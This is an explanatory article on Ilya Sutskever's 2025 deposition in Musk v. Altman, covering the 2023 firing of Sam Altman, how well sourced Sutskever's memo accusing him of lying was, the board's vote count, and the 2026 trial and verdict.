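# Ilya Sutskever's 2025 deposition in Musk v. Altman

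## What was the deposition, and why was Sutskever questioned?

On 1 October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, gave a deposition in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk brought the lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before a trial, outside the courtroom, while a court reporter records the testimony. Much of Sutskever's testimony that later became public concerns five days in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and, shortly before it, had sent some of his fellow directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying.

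### The firing and the return

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, a strategist at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman with a few minutes' notice and removed Brockman as chairman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. Brockman resigned within hours of the firing. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer,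 ran the company until Sunday, when the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. By Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to remain on the new one. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and in March 2024 the firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

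### What Musk claimed

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contributions in the early years at $38 million; other accounts give totals of around $44 million. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August. The core allegation in his amended complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), was that Altman and Brockman exploited his altruism to lure him into funding the venture, while only pretending to share his concerns.

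The most important legal idea in the case was the charitable trust. Someone who accepts money for a stated charitable purpose may have a duty to use it for that purpose, and Musk argued that OpenAI had broken such a duty by becoming a profit-seeking company. It was uncertain from the start whether his donations had created a trust. In March 2025 the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called that question a "toss-up" when she refused to block the company's conversion, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a running list of events in the case.

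The suit narrowed before trial. OpenAI (2026) told the court in April 2026 that four of Musk's 26 original claims against it and its executives remained for trial. These were unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. Musk dropped the fraud claims days before jury selection (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he still sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's October 2025 for-profit conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI responded that Musk wanted to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

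### Why the firing came into it

Lawyers for OpenAI and Musk fought over whether the board's 2023 firing of Altman belonged in a case about promises made to Musk as a donor years earlier. In July 2025, Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who supervised discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over evidence to the other), ordered OpenAI to produce its documents on the firing. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that Hixson found them relevant to the charitable trust and fraud claims. The same ruling gave Musk material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

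Musk's case depended on what Altman had told him and whether Altman had meant it, so his side later used the board's dismissal of Altman over concerns about his candour. Sutskever was an obvious witness because he had sat on that board and written the memo.

Even so, the lawyers still disputed the scope of Hixson's ruling at the deposition. When OpenAI's lawyer asked how often Toner and McCauley had come to the office, Sutskever's lawyer objected that the judge had allowed questions about the termination but had said nothing about the board's process or where its members lived. OpenAI's lawyer replied that these topics related to the termination and continued the questioning.

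### The day of testimony

The deposition was recorded on video in San Francisco. Steven Molo of MoloLamken questioned Sutskever for Musk, and Sarah Eddy of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz questioned him for OpenAI. Russell Cohen of Dechert appeared for Microsoft. Simona Agnolucci of Cooley led the team representing Sutskever, who was a witness, not a defendant.

Press reports of a ten-hour deposition count the whole day, including breaks. Federal rules normally limit a deposition to seven hours of testimony, and Agnolucci told Eddy that she would not make her client available for longer. The last session began at 8:01 p.m.

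Depositions take place without a judge present. A lawyer who objects to a question states the objection for the record, the witness normally answers anyway, and a judge decides later whether the answer can be used. Most of Agnolucci's many objections were of this kind, but on a few subjects she instructed Sutskever not to answer. One was the dollar value of his OpenAI shares, which she treated as private financial information. Another was the whereabouts of copies of the Brockman memo, a separate document in which Sutskever had criticised Greg Brockman. She invoked the confidentiality of his dealings with his lawyers on that subject. Sutskever complied, saying he had to obey his attorney. Molo complained that Agnolucci had done nothing all day except object. Late in the evening the two lawyers talked over each other so much that the court reporter stopped taking the record until they could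 behave professionally.

The lawyers were still in dispute when the session ended. Molo said the deposition remained open because Sutskever's side had not handed over the Brockman memo and the questions about money had not been answered. Agnolucci replied that Musk's lawyers had known of the memo and never asked for it, and that she would not bring her client back. Eddy complained that Musk's team had shown Sutskever exhibits with passages already highlighted, while the other lawyers received clean copies.

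Musk's lawyers took the dispute to Hixson, who largely sided with them. On 17 October he ordered Sutskever to produce the memo and to sit for a second deposition about his stake. The request for the memo came late because everyone had thought it was "self-deleting", according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake*. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) mistakenly describes it as a memo by Brockman. Sutskever resisted, calling the order "clearly erroneous", and Musk asked for contempt proceedings against him. Hixson declined because his order had set no deadline, and then set one of 5 November, as CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* relates. On 31 October Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order to produce the memo. She wrote that OpenAI's board had reviewed it before firing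 Altman (quoted in MLex, 2025).

### What became public

Sutskever's lawyers designated the whole transcript "attorneys' eyes only" when the deposition opened, but parts of it soon lost that protection. By 2 November 2025, Sun (2025) was describing the testimony at length in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*.

The published text of the deposition covered pages 128 to 132, 166 to 169, 300 to 312, and a closing stretch from page 349. If that stretch ran to page 365, 39 pages were published, about a tenth of the transcript. Some coverage overstated how much had come out. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), a blog post of 6 November, reported that a 365-page transcript had appeared that week. The missing pages include Cohen's questions for Microsoft and most of Molo's examination, so the absence of a statement from the published pages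 is poor evidence that Sutskever did not make it.

The Altman memo did not come with the transcript either. It was Exhibit 19 at the deposition, and under an agreement between the lawyers, Sutskever's team kept the marked copy and the other parties had three days to return theirs. Eddy reserved OpenAI's right to dispute this arrangement. Readers in November 2025 had only the passages the lawyers had read aloud and Sutskever's answers about them.

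The court unsealed further evidence in January 2026, and round-ups such as techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) quote from other depositions, including that of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge in a separate set of copyright lawsuits ordered OpenAI to hand over deposition transcripts from the Musk case. The order gave more lawyers access to the transcripts but did not make them public.

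### What Sutskever stood to gain or lose

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. At the deposition he would say only that he still had a financial interest in the company and that this interest had risen in value since he left. At the trial in May 2026, he put his stake at about $7 billion. Musk's lawyers had argued, according to Hemmadi's summary, that a holding in the company might colour his testimony. Musk was asking for enormous damages and for the conversion to be undone, so a win for Musk could have cost Sutskever a great deal of money.

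When asked who was paying his legal fees, Sutskever said he was not sure and had received no bills. He thought OpenAI was probably paying because he did not know who else it would be. He denied that anyone at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers, and recalled that his girlfriend at the time had found Agnolucci. He also said he had never discussed the lawsuit with Altman or Brockman, and had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year before.

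However, Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, which he founded in 2024. It competes with OpenAI for researchers and investors, so he might not mind seeing OpenAI's leadership embarrassed. CTech reported that the company had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

These interests do not fully offset each other, but they help somewhat in judging the testimony. When Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had thought Altman a habitual liar, he was speaking against OpenAI, in which he held billions and which was probably paying his lawyers, so financial gain is a weak explanation for inventing the claim. His concessions to Eddy, especially that he had relied on secondhand knowledge, helped OpenAI and therefore deserve more suspicion. But they were also embarrassing to him, and people do not usually make such admissions lightly.

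### The trial and the verdict

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March, limited what the jury could hear about Altman's firing. Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had consulted lawyers about the episode, but barred them from saying that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation, because that would have required a "mini-trial" on the WilmerHale review. She also excluded as hearsay a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article about the firing and any deposition testimony that quoted or responded to it, and told the parties to apply the same approach elsewhere. Molo and Eddy had both questioned Sutskever about the article, which was Exhibit 20. Some of his most quoted answers, including his confirmation that he had been waiting for the right moment to replace Altman, were responses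 to sentences from it.

The order did not stop lawyers from asking about the same facts directly. When Sutskever testified in May 2026, he said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, Bloomberg Government reported. According to its article *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's team returned to the firing throughout the trial to argue that even OpenAI's board had not trusted its chief executive. In closing, Molo told the jurors that the defendants could not win if they did not believe Altman. Eddy, closing for OpenAI, said that the documents and every other important witness corroborated Altman's testimony.

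On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI had argued that Musk knew of and supported the for-profit plans, and sued only once OpenAI had become a serious competitor to xAI. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman lied to his board or whether Sutskever's account of him was accurate.

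Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. DW reported that the judge had already suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing of the suit was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Gonzalez Rogers had put Musk's separate antitrust claims on hold in April 2025. By late May, Musk's lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase of the case on those claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). In July he won an order that could lead to the court considering them (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

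## What did the memo allege, and how good was its evidence?

In autumn 2023 Sutskever told the independent directors about his complaints against Altman, and after some of these conversations they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three directors, and he could not remember when. He collected the screenshots, wrote the Altman memo around them and sent it only to the independent directors.

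Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he worried it might leak, though he could only call this a "generalized concern". He did not send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only person at OpenAI he thought he had probably shown it to beforehand.

On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this was his view at the time and that he had already told the directors so. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He also sent the directors the Brockman memo, which he agreed was similar, but the published testimony includes almost nothing about its contents.

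Sutskever had therefore made his accusations before he assembled the evidence for them. He wrote the memo to argue for dismissing Altman, not to report the results of an investigation. He said he had been "pretty careful" with it and had wanted to paint a picture from many small pieces of evidence. Small pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but far fewer are needed when they come from different people.

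### Who told Sutskever what

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Eddy, questioning for OpenAI, went through the memo with Sutskever, repeatedly asking who had told him something and whether he had checked it.

| Allegation | Sutskever's source | Did he check? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about a lawyer's view of a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | He did not speak to the lawyer, Jason Kwon |
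| Altman pitted Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | He described no check |
| Altman would not take a position on Dario Amodei's demands | Eddy did not ask; the memo names Sutskever as a party to the dispute | He described no check |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things | His own experience, at least in part | Eddy did not ask |
| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Screenshots from Murati | He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended relevant meetings |
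| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Murati, repeating Brad Lightcap | He did not speak to Lightcap |
| Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |

Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named. Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him, and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. By the time of the deposition, he thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

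In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to two OpenAI researchers, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named another colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had talked to McGrew or Ryder, and he had never raised it with the other directors. As far as he knew, no director had spoken to Welinder.

The directors did speak to Murati herself, so they did not have to take Sutskever's word for what she believed. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that these conversations were a significant factor in the decision to fire Altman. But hearing from Murati both directly and through Sutskever is no substitute for hearing from Kwon, Yoon or Lightcap.

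### Murati's reliability

Much of the memo came from Murati, so its value as evidence depends heavily on how reliable she is. She had complaints about Altman at least a year before he was fired. Field describes a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman directly, in which Murati wrote that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She also asked him to bring his concerns to her rather than let her hear them from others. She did not invent her grievances for the memo, but the parts Field quotes are about bad management and don't accuse Altman of lying.

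She went further under oath, in a video deposition that the jury watched at the trial on 6 May 2026. She answered "Not always" when asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. She answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another. Those two answers support two of the three charges on the memo's first page, and "Not always" partly supports the third, that he lied.

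Her conduct during the crisis complicates her value as a witness. She was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over one night that weekend, and in one she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She did not hint in that message that she had supplied some of those reasons. Toner said she was "remarkably passive" after the firing and had seemed uninterested in telling her own team about her part in it.

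Murati and Sutskever also gave different impressions of whether she had wanted Altman removed. Sutskever told the jury that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters. Murati said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Both accounts could be true. Murati could have discussed the removal without favouring it, or favoured it at first and changed her mind when she came to fear that OpenAI was about to collapse.

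Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has some reason to want Altman to look bad. But she had worked to get him reinstated, and her testimony made her own behaviour look worse, so it seems unlikely that she made up the basic facts. She may still have interpreted some of them in the least favourable way, and a second source would have been most useful for checking those interpretations.

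### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

The section on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed OpenAI's models for safety before release, best shows how the memo's evidence worked. Under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", the memo alleged that Altman falsely told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the DSB. GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. "Jason" was Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel.

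Sutskever could confirm almost none of this. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter, did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and could not remember whether Kwon was general counsel at the time. Eddy asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed the review. He said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," but that at the time he thought he did, from secondhand knowledge.

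Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. He was conceding that he'd had poor grounds for certainty, but not that the allegation was wrong.

Murati did have firsthand knowledge. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the DSB, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, that was true, she said, "No." After speaking to Altman, she had gone to Kwon and confirmed that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing", which she called "misalignment". She made sure the model went through the DSB anyway, to be safe.

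Peters does not name the model, but Tasha McCauley's deposition makes it very likely that this was the same episode. According to *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), McCauley agreed that Altman's misrepresentation of the legal department's position on GPT-4 Turbo was one of the incidents behind the firing, and said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". She treated it as separate from other complaints about safety reviews, which concerned enhancements to GPT-4 and a test of the model in India.

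Murati's account shows that Sutskever had passed on a story from someone who took part in both conversations. It also shows that the review took place, which he could not confirm. Murati repeated her story under penalty of perjury, but her testimony does not independently confirm the memo because she was its source.

It also does not prove that Altman lied. Murati knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but proving a lie would also require knowing what Kwon had told Altman and whether Altman had understood him. Lawyers often give qualified answers, and a chief executive in a hurry might hear "probably not required" as "not required". Kwon could clear up much of this, but none of these accounts includes his side. Murati's testimony, as reported, also leaves open whether Altman opposed the review once she had arranged it.

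Still, the allegation is stronger than Eddy's questions made it seem. Murati caught the false statement about whether lawyers had waived a safety check only because she asked, and such a statement, even if careless, is a serious matter for a board whose job was to oversee safety.

### Quarrels among executives

The section "Pitting People Against Each Other" drew on events from OpenAI's earlier years. Two of its examples involved the siblings Daniela and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Sutskever's only source for the claim that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Murati was Murati herself.

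The complaint involving Dario Amodei is odder. According to the memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Altman had not taken a firm position. Eddy asked why Sutskever blamed Altman for something Amodei had tried to do. Sutskever replied that he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He felt that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright, though he admitted he did not know precisely what they were. This may well be a fair criticism of Altman's indecision as a manager, but it does little to support a charge of lying.

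The evidence is stronger for the episode involving Jakub Pachocki, the researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Here the memo accused Altman of lying, undermining both Murati and Sutskever, and pitting Pachocki against Sutskever. Asked what the lie was, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Sutskever knew what Altman had told him firsthand, not through Murati, but he presumably learned what Altman had told Pachocki from Pachocki or someone else. He does not explain how he found out in the published testimony.

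Eddy then asked whether Sutskever had perceived this as lying. Agnolucci objected that the questioning was close to harassment and threatened to shut it down, and Eddy moved on without getting an answer. The question was a good one because someone who gives two rivals different accounts of their future may be deceiving them, or may have changed his mind or be putting off an unpleasant conversation.

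However, Murati described the same habit from her own dealings with Altman. Khaleej Times reported her testimony that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Two senior executives, each with some direct experience, therefore made the same complaint, which makes it the best-supported part of the memo's general charge, even though there is still little detail about the Pachocki episode.

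Another section was titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". It included screenshots of Murati's review of Altman and referred to meetings between the two that Diane Yoon had attended. Yoon could therefore have supported or corrected Murati's account, but Sutskever did not approach her. Murati's 2022 document shows that she gave Altman blunt feedback, but not that he punished her for it.

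The memo also reproduced text messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever at first could not remember how he got them, then said he thought they had come from Murati. Messages written by the two men he was accusing could be better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting. But nobody read them aloud in the published part of the deposition, so readers cannot judge how much they proved.

### Y Combinator and Stripe

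The memo's weakest claims were about what Altman and Brockman had done before OpenAI. Altman had run Y Combinator (YC), a company that funds and advises startups. Sutskever wrote in the memo that YC had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors": creating chaos, starting lots of new projects and pitting people against each other. He got this from Murati, who was recounting a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, so the story had passed through at least three people before the directors read it.

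Paul Graham, YC's co-founder, gave a different account in May 2024, in response to Toner's claim in a podcast interview that YC had fired Altman. Graham denied this and said that Altman was leading both YC and OpenAI, YC asked him to choose one, and he chose OpenAI. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, an essay on the interview, points out that Graham and Altman appear to be on good terms, and that this can count for or against Graham's credibility. He might be protecting a friend, or the two might still be friends because YC didn't fire Altman.

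The essay also argues that a man who gives up one of two incompatible jobs only when told to has not quite left freely. This is reasonable, and it lends some support to the memo's phrase "pushed out", which is milder than Toner's "fired". But Sutskever used the episode in the memo as evidence that Altman had been removed before for the same faults, and Graham's account contradicts that. Graham described a conflict between two jobs and said nothing about chaos or setting people against each other. Toner's statement is not clearly independent evidence, because she had read the memo and may have been repeating it.

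The evidence is even weaker for the claim about Stripe, the payments company where Brockman had worked before OpenAI. Sutskever wrote in the memo that it was his "understanding" that Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Murati had told him so, and there is no indication of how she knew. Sutskever could have asked Brockman, a colleague and fellow director, but that would have been hard to do without revealing what he was working on.

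An exchange from October 2022, which Heath quotes, is weak evidence against the claim. Brockman wrote that he was about to meet Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, to show him a new model and ask whether he wanted to buy into OpenAI. The two were evidently on good enough terms to discuss business seven years after Brockman left Stripe. People sometimes make up after a firing, so this does not disprove the claim, but the memo offered no evidence for it.

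Neither story was needed to make the case against Altman. Including them did some harm, because the directors had no obvious way to tell a rumour about Stripe from an allegation that Murati could back with screenshots. The stories also gave Eddy easy material for her questions.

### Altman's reply, and a colleague's

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026, the day after Sutskever told the jury that he had written the memo. Molo began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so," then changed this to a plain yes when Molo pressed him, according to Harrison Dupré's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. He added that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that he answered "I do not think so" when asked whether he had misled people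 in business.

Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange. Altman said he typically told the truth but had occasionally lied, and conceded that he had heard people call him deceptive. He doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason for firing him, and said the directors had asked him to come back the next morning.

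His admission to the occasional lie got attention, though almost anyone answering honestly would have to make it. It matters more that his answers are all about his character in general. He doesn't say in any of these accounts what Kwon told him about GPT-4 Turbo, or what he told Pachocki.

Altman's lawyers filed a brief after the cross-examination accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", the newsletter Tech Brew reported. They were objecting to Molo's questions, which ranged well beyond the memo and included a suggestion that Altman had misled the Senate about his stake in OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers had reminded the jurors that lawyers' questions are not evidence. "Unsubstantiated" would describe the memo's claims about YC and Stripe quite well, but not its DSB allegation, which a witness had by then supported under oath.

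The warmest defence of Altman had come earlier, from Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, when the deposition became public in November 2025. Achiam wrote that it pained him to see what "tawdry, extreme stuff" people would believe about Altman, and that he expected history to judge Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in full in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* and disagrees with it. He thinks Altman has a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even compared with other chief executives, but would still not swap him for a generic replacement.

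Achiam worked for Altman, which is a reason for some caution, but he had also recently criticised OpenAI's legal tactics in public. He knew Altman far better than most people commenting on the transcript did. His statement has some value as a character reference, but he did not dispute any particular episode in the memo.

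## Why did Sutskever wait a year, and why did he change sides?

Sutskever told Eddy at the deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" before November 2023. He said "planning" was the wrong word because removal "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He eventually had one after several directors left. By 2025 he could not remember who they were or why they had left.

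### Counting the votes

A year before the firing, the board had nine members, but three left before it happened. Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left in March 2023. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left that summer to run for president.

| Period | Directors | Votes for a majority | Sutskever plus the independent directors |
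|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 2023 | 9 | 5 | 4, one short |
| After Hoffman and Zilis left | 7 | 4 | 4, just enough |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 4 | 4, just enough |

Zvi also concludes that the departures made a majority possible. By this count, one had been possible since March, so the departures alone cannot explain why Sutskever waited until the autumn. He needed the votes of all three independent directors and probably did not know whether they would support him. He told Eddy that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023. If one of the three had refused, he would have had no majority, and Altman might have found out.

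His belief that the old majority favoured Altman was also partly a guess. Hoffman fits that description fairly well. In an October 2022 exchange that Heath quotes, Sutskever said he "felt betrayed" because Hoffman had founded a competitor, Inflection, while Altman defended Hoffman as "generally a good board member". Zilis's position is less clear. She testified that she had complained internally that ChatGPT was released without notice to the board, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). But she also texted Altman her good wishes after the firing. Musk's team called her as a witness, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on her account of her early doubts.

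Altman was also trying to change the board. In her deposition, which Heath quotes, Toner said Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own competing models would disqualify someone, and Quora was not training any. At Toner's urging, Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had never tried to resolve the supposed conflict, and came to think that he and Brockman had wanted an excuse to remove a director who was becoming more active.

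If D'Angelo had left while Hurd was still on the board, Sutskever could have counted on at most three votes out of six. By autumn, the danger was that new directors would side with Altman. Altman had proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and expected Hurd to return. Two more allies would have split an eight-member board evenly. Sutskever did not give this as a reason in the published testimony, but it may help explain why he moved so fast after waiting so long.

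Press reports from the trial in May 2026 suggest that Sutskever did more during the year than this. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified to spending about a year gathering evidence for the board, and that he confirmed he had been *thinking* about removing Altman for at least a year. Bloomberg Government mentions only the thinking. In *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), one entry refers to a year of concerns and another, from CNN, refers to "months" of gathering evidence.

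None of these reports quotes Sutskever on how long he spent gathering evidence, and only the official trial transcript could settle what he said. At the deposition, he said he had collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. The most likely explanation is that Reuters combined two separate answers. The difference matters because spending a year collecting evidence against Altman would have been very close to the planning that Sutskever had denied under oath.

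### Toner's paper

Sutskever had supported removing Toner from the board shortly before he helped her remove Altman. In October 2023 she published a paper that, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, included some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. When Eddy asked about the criticism, Sutskever did not remember it, but he did remember that the paper praised Anthropic. He thought it a "strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her leaving the board with at least Altman and had expressed support for it "at least at one point".

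Sutskever did not explain in the published pages when or why he changed his mind, but other witnesses described an incident that may have contributed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Altman told Sutskever that another director, McCauley, had suggested Toner should resign. McCauley denied having said it, and she agreed in her deposition that this misrepresentation was one of the incidents behind Altman's firing.

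This is better evidence than most of what Sutskever put in the Altman memo. Sutskever knew what Altman had told him and McCauley knew what she had said. Both sat on the board, so the directors could compare the two accounts without relying on Murati. It still doesn't prove that Altman lied, since he might have exaggerated or misread a vaguer remark. Wang reports that at the trial Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" with the board and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

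Sutskever may also have agreed with Altman about Toner to hide that he had, by then, spent a year wanting Altman gone. The published testimony does not rule this out.

### The rushed process

Asked about the steps that led to the removal, Sutskever said "the process was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He repeated this at trial and added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

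Toner's testimony supports Sutskever's account that the board acted hastily. Field and Lopatto report that the directors did not let Altman or Brockman give their side, did not pull their HR files, and took no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. Microsoft's Satya Nadella called the firing "amateur city" and told the court that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind it.

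The directors had reason to keep quiet, because every extra person they consulted made it more likely that Altman would find out. But they could still have prepared a detailed explanation in secret and released it once Altman was out. Sutskever's blaming of his colleagues' inexperience is fair only if he includes himself. He was a director too, he knew the company far better than Toner or McCauley did, and he had not called the people he named in his own memo.

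### The reversal

The lawyers showed Sutskever a *Wall Street Journal* article claiming that he had expected employees to cheer. He corrected this, saying he had "not expected them to feel strongly either way". When Eddy asked why, he replied, "That's what I thought."

He was badly wrong. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and most of them threatened to go. On Monday 20 November, Sutskever said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the firing and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He may have been slow to see the danger. According to Reuters, he testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan.

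Sutskever's explanation for changing sides has stayed the same. At the deposition he said he withdrew his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he told the jury in May 2026, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Journalists disagree about what he was referring to when he used the phrase "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. Observer thinks he meant his call for Altman's return, while Wang apparently thinks he meant the firing. Observer's reading makes more sense, because Sutskever had not thought of the firing as a long shot.

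Murati shared his fear. She said at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would very probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Both were defending their own choices, so neither is neutral, but their fear was reasonable because more than 90% of the staff were threatening to resign.

Money is another possible motive. Heath describes a text in which Brad Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Sutskever had about $4 billion at stake, and somebody was at least considering a deal that left him out. At the deposition he said he had not been concerned about losing his equity, but Molo had asked him specifically about the Saturday. By Monday, when he signed the employees' letter, the risk was much greater.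 Still, someone motivated mainly by his shares would probably not have fired a popular chief executive. His own account, that he had put his life into OpenAI and "simply cared for it", is at least as plausible.

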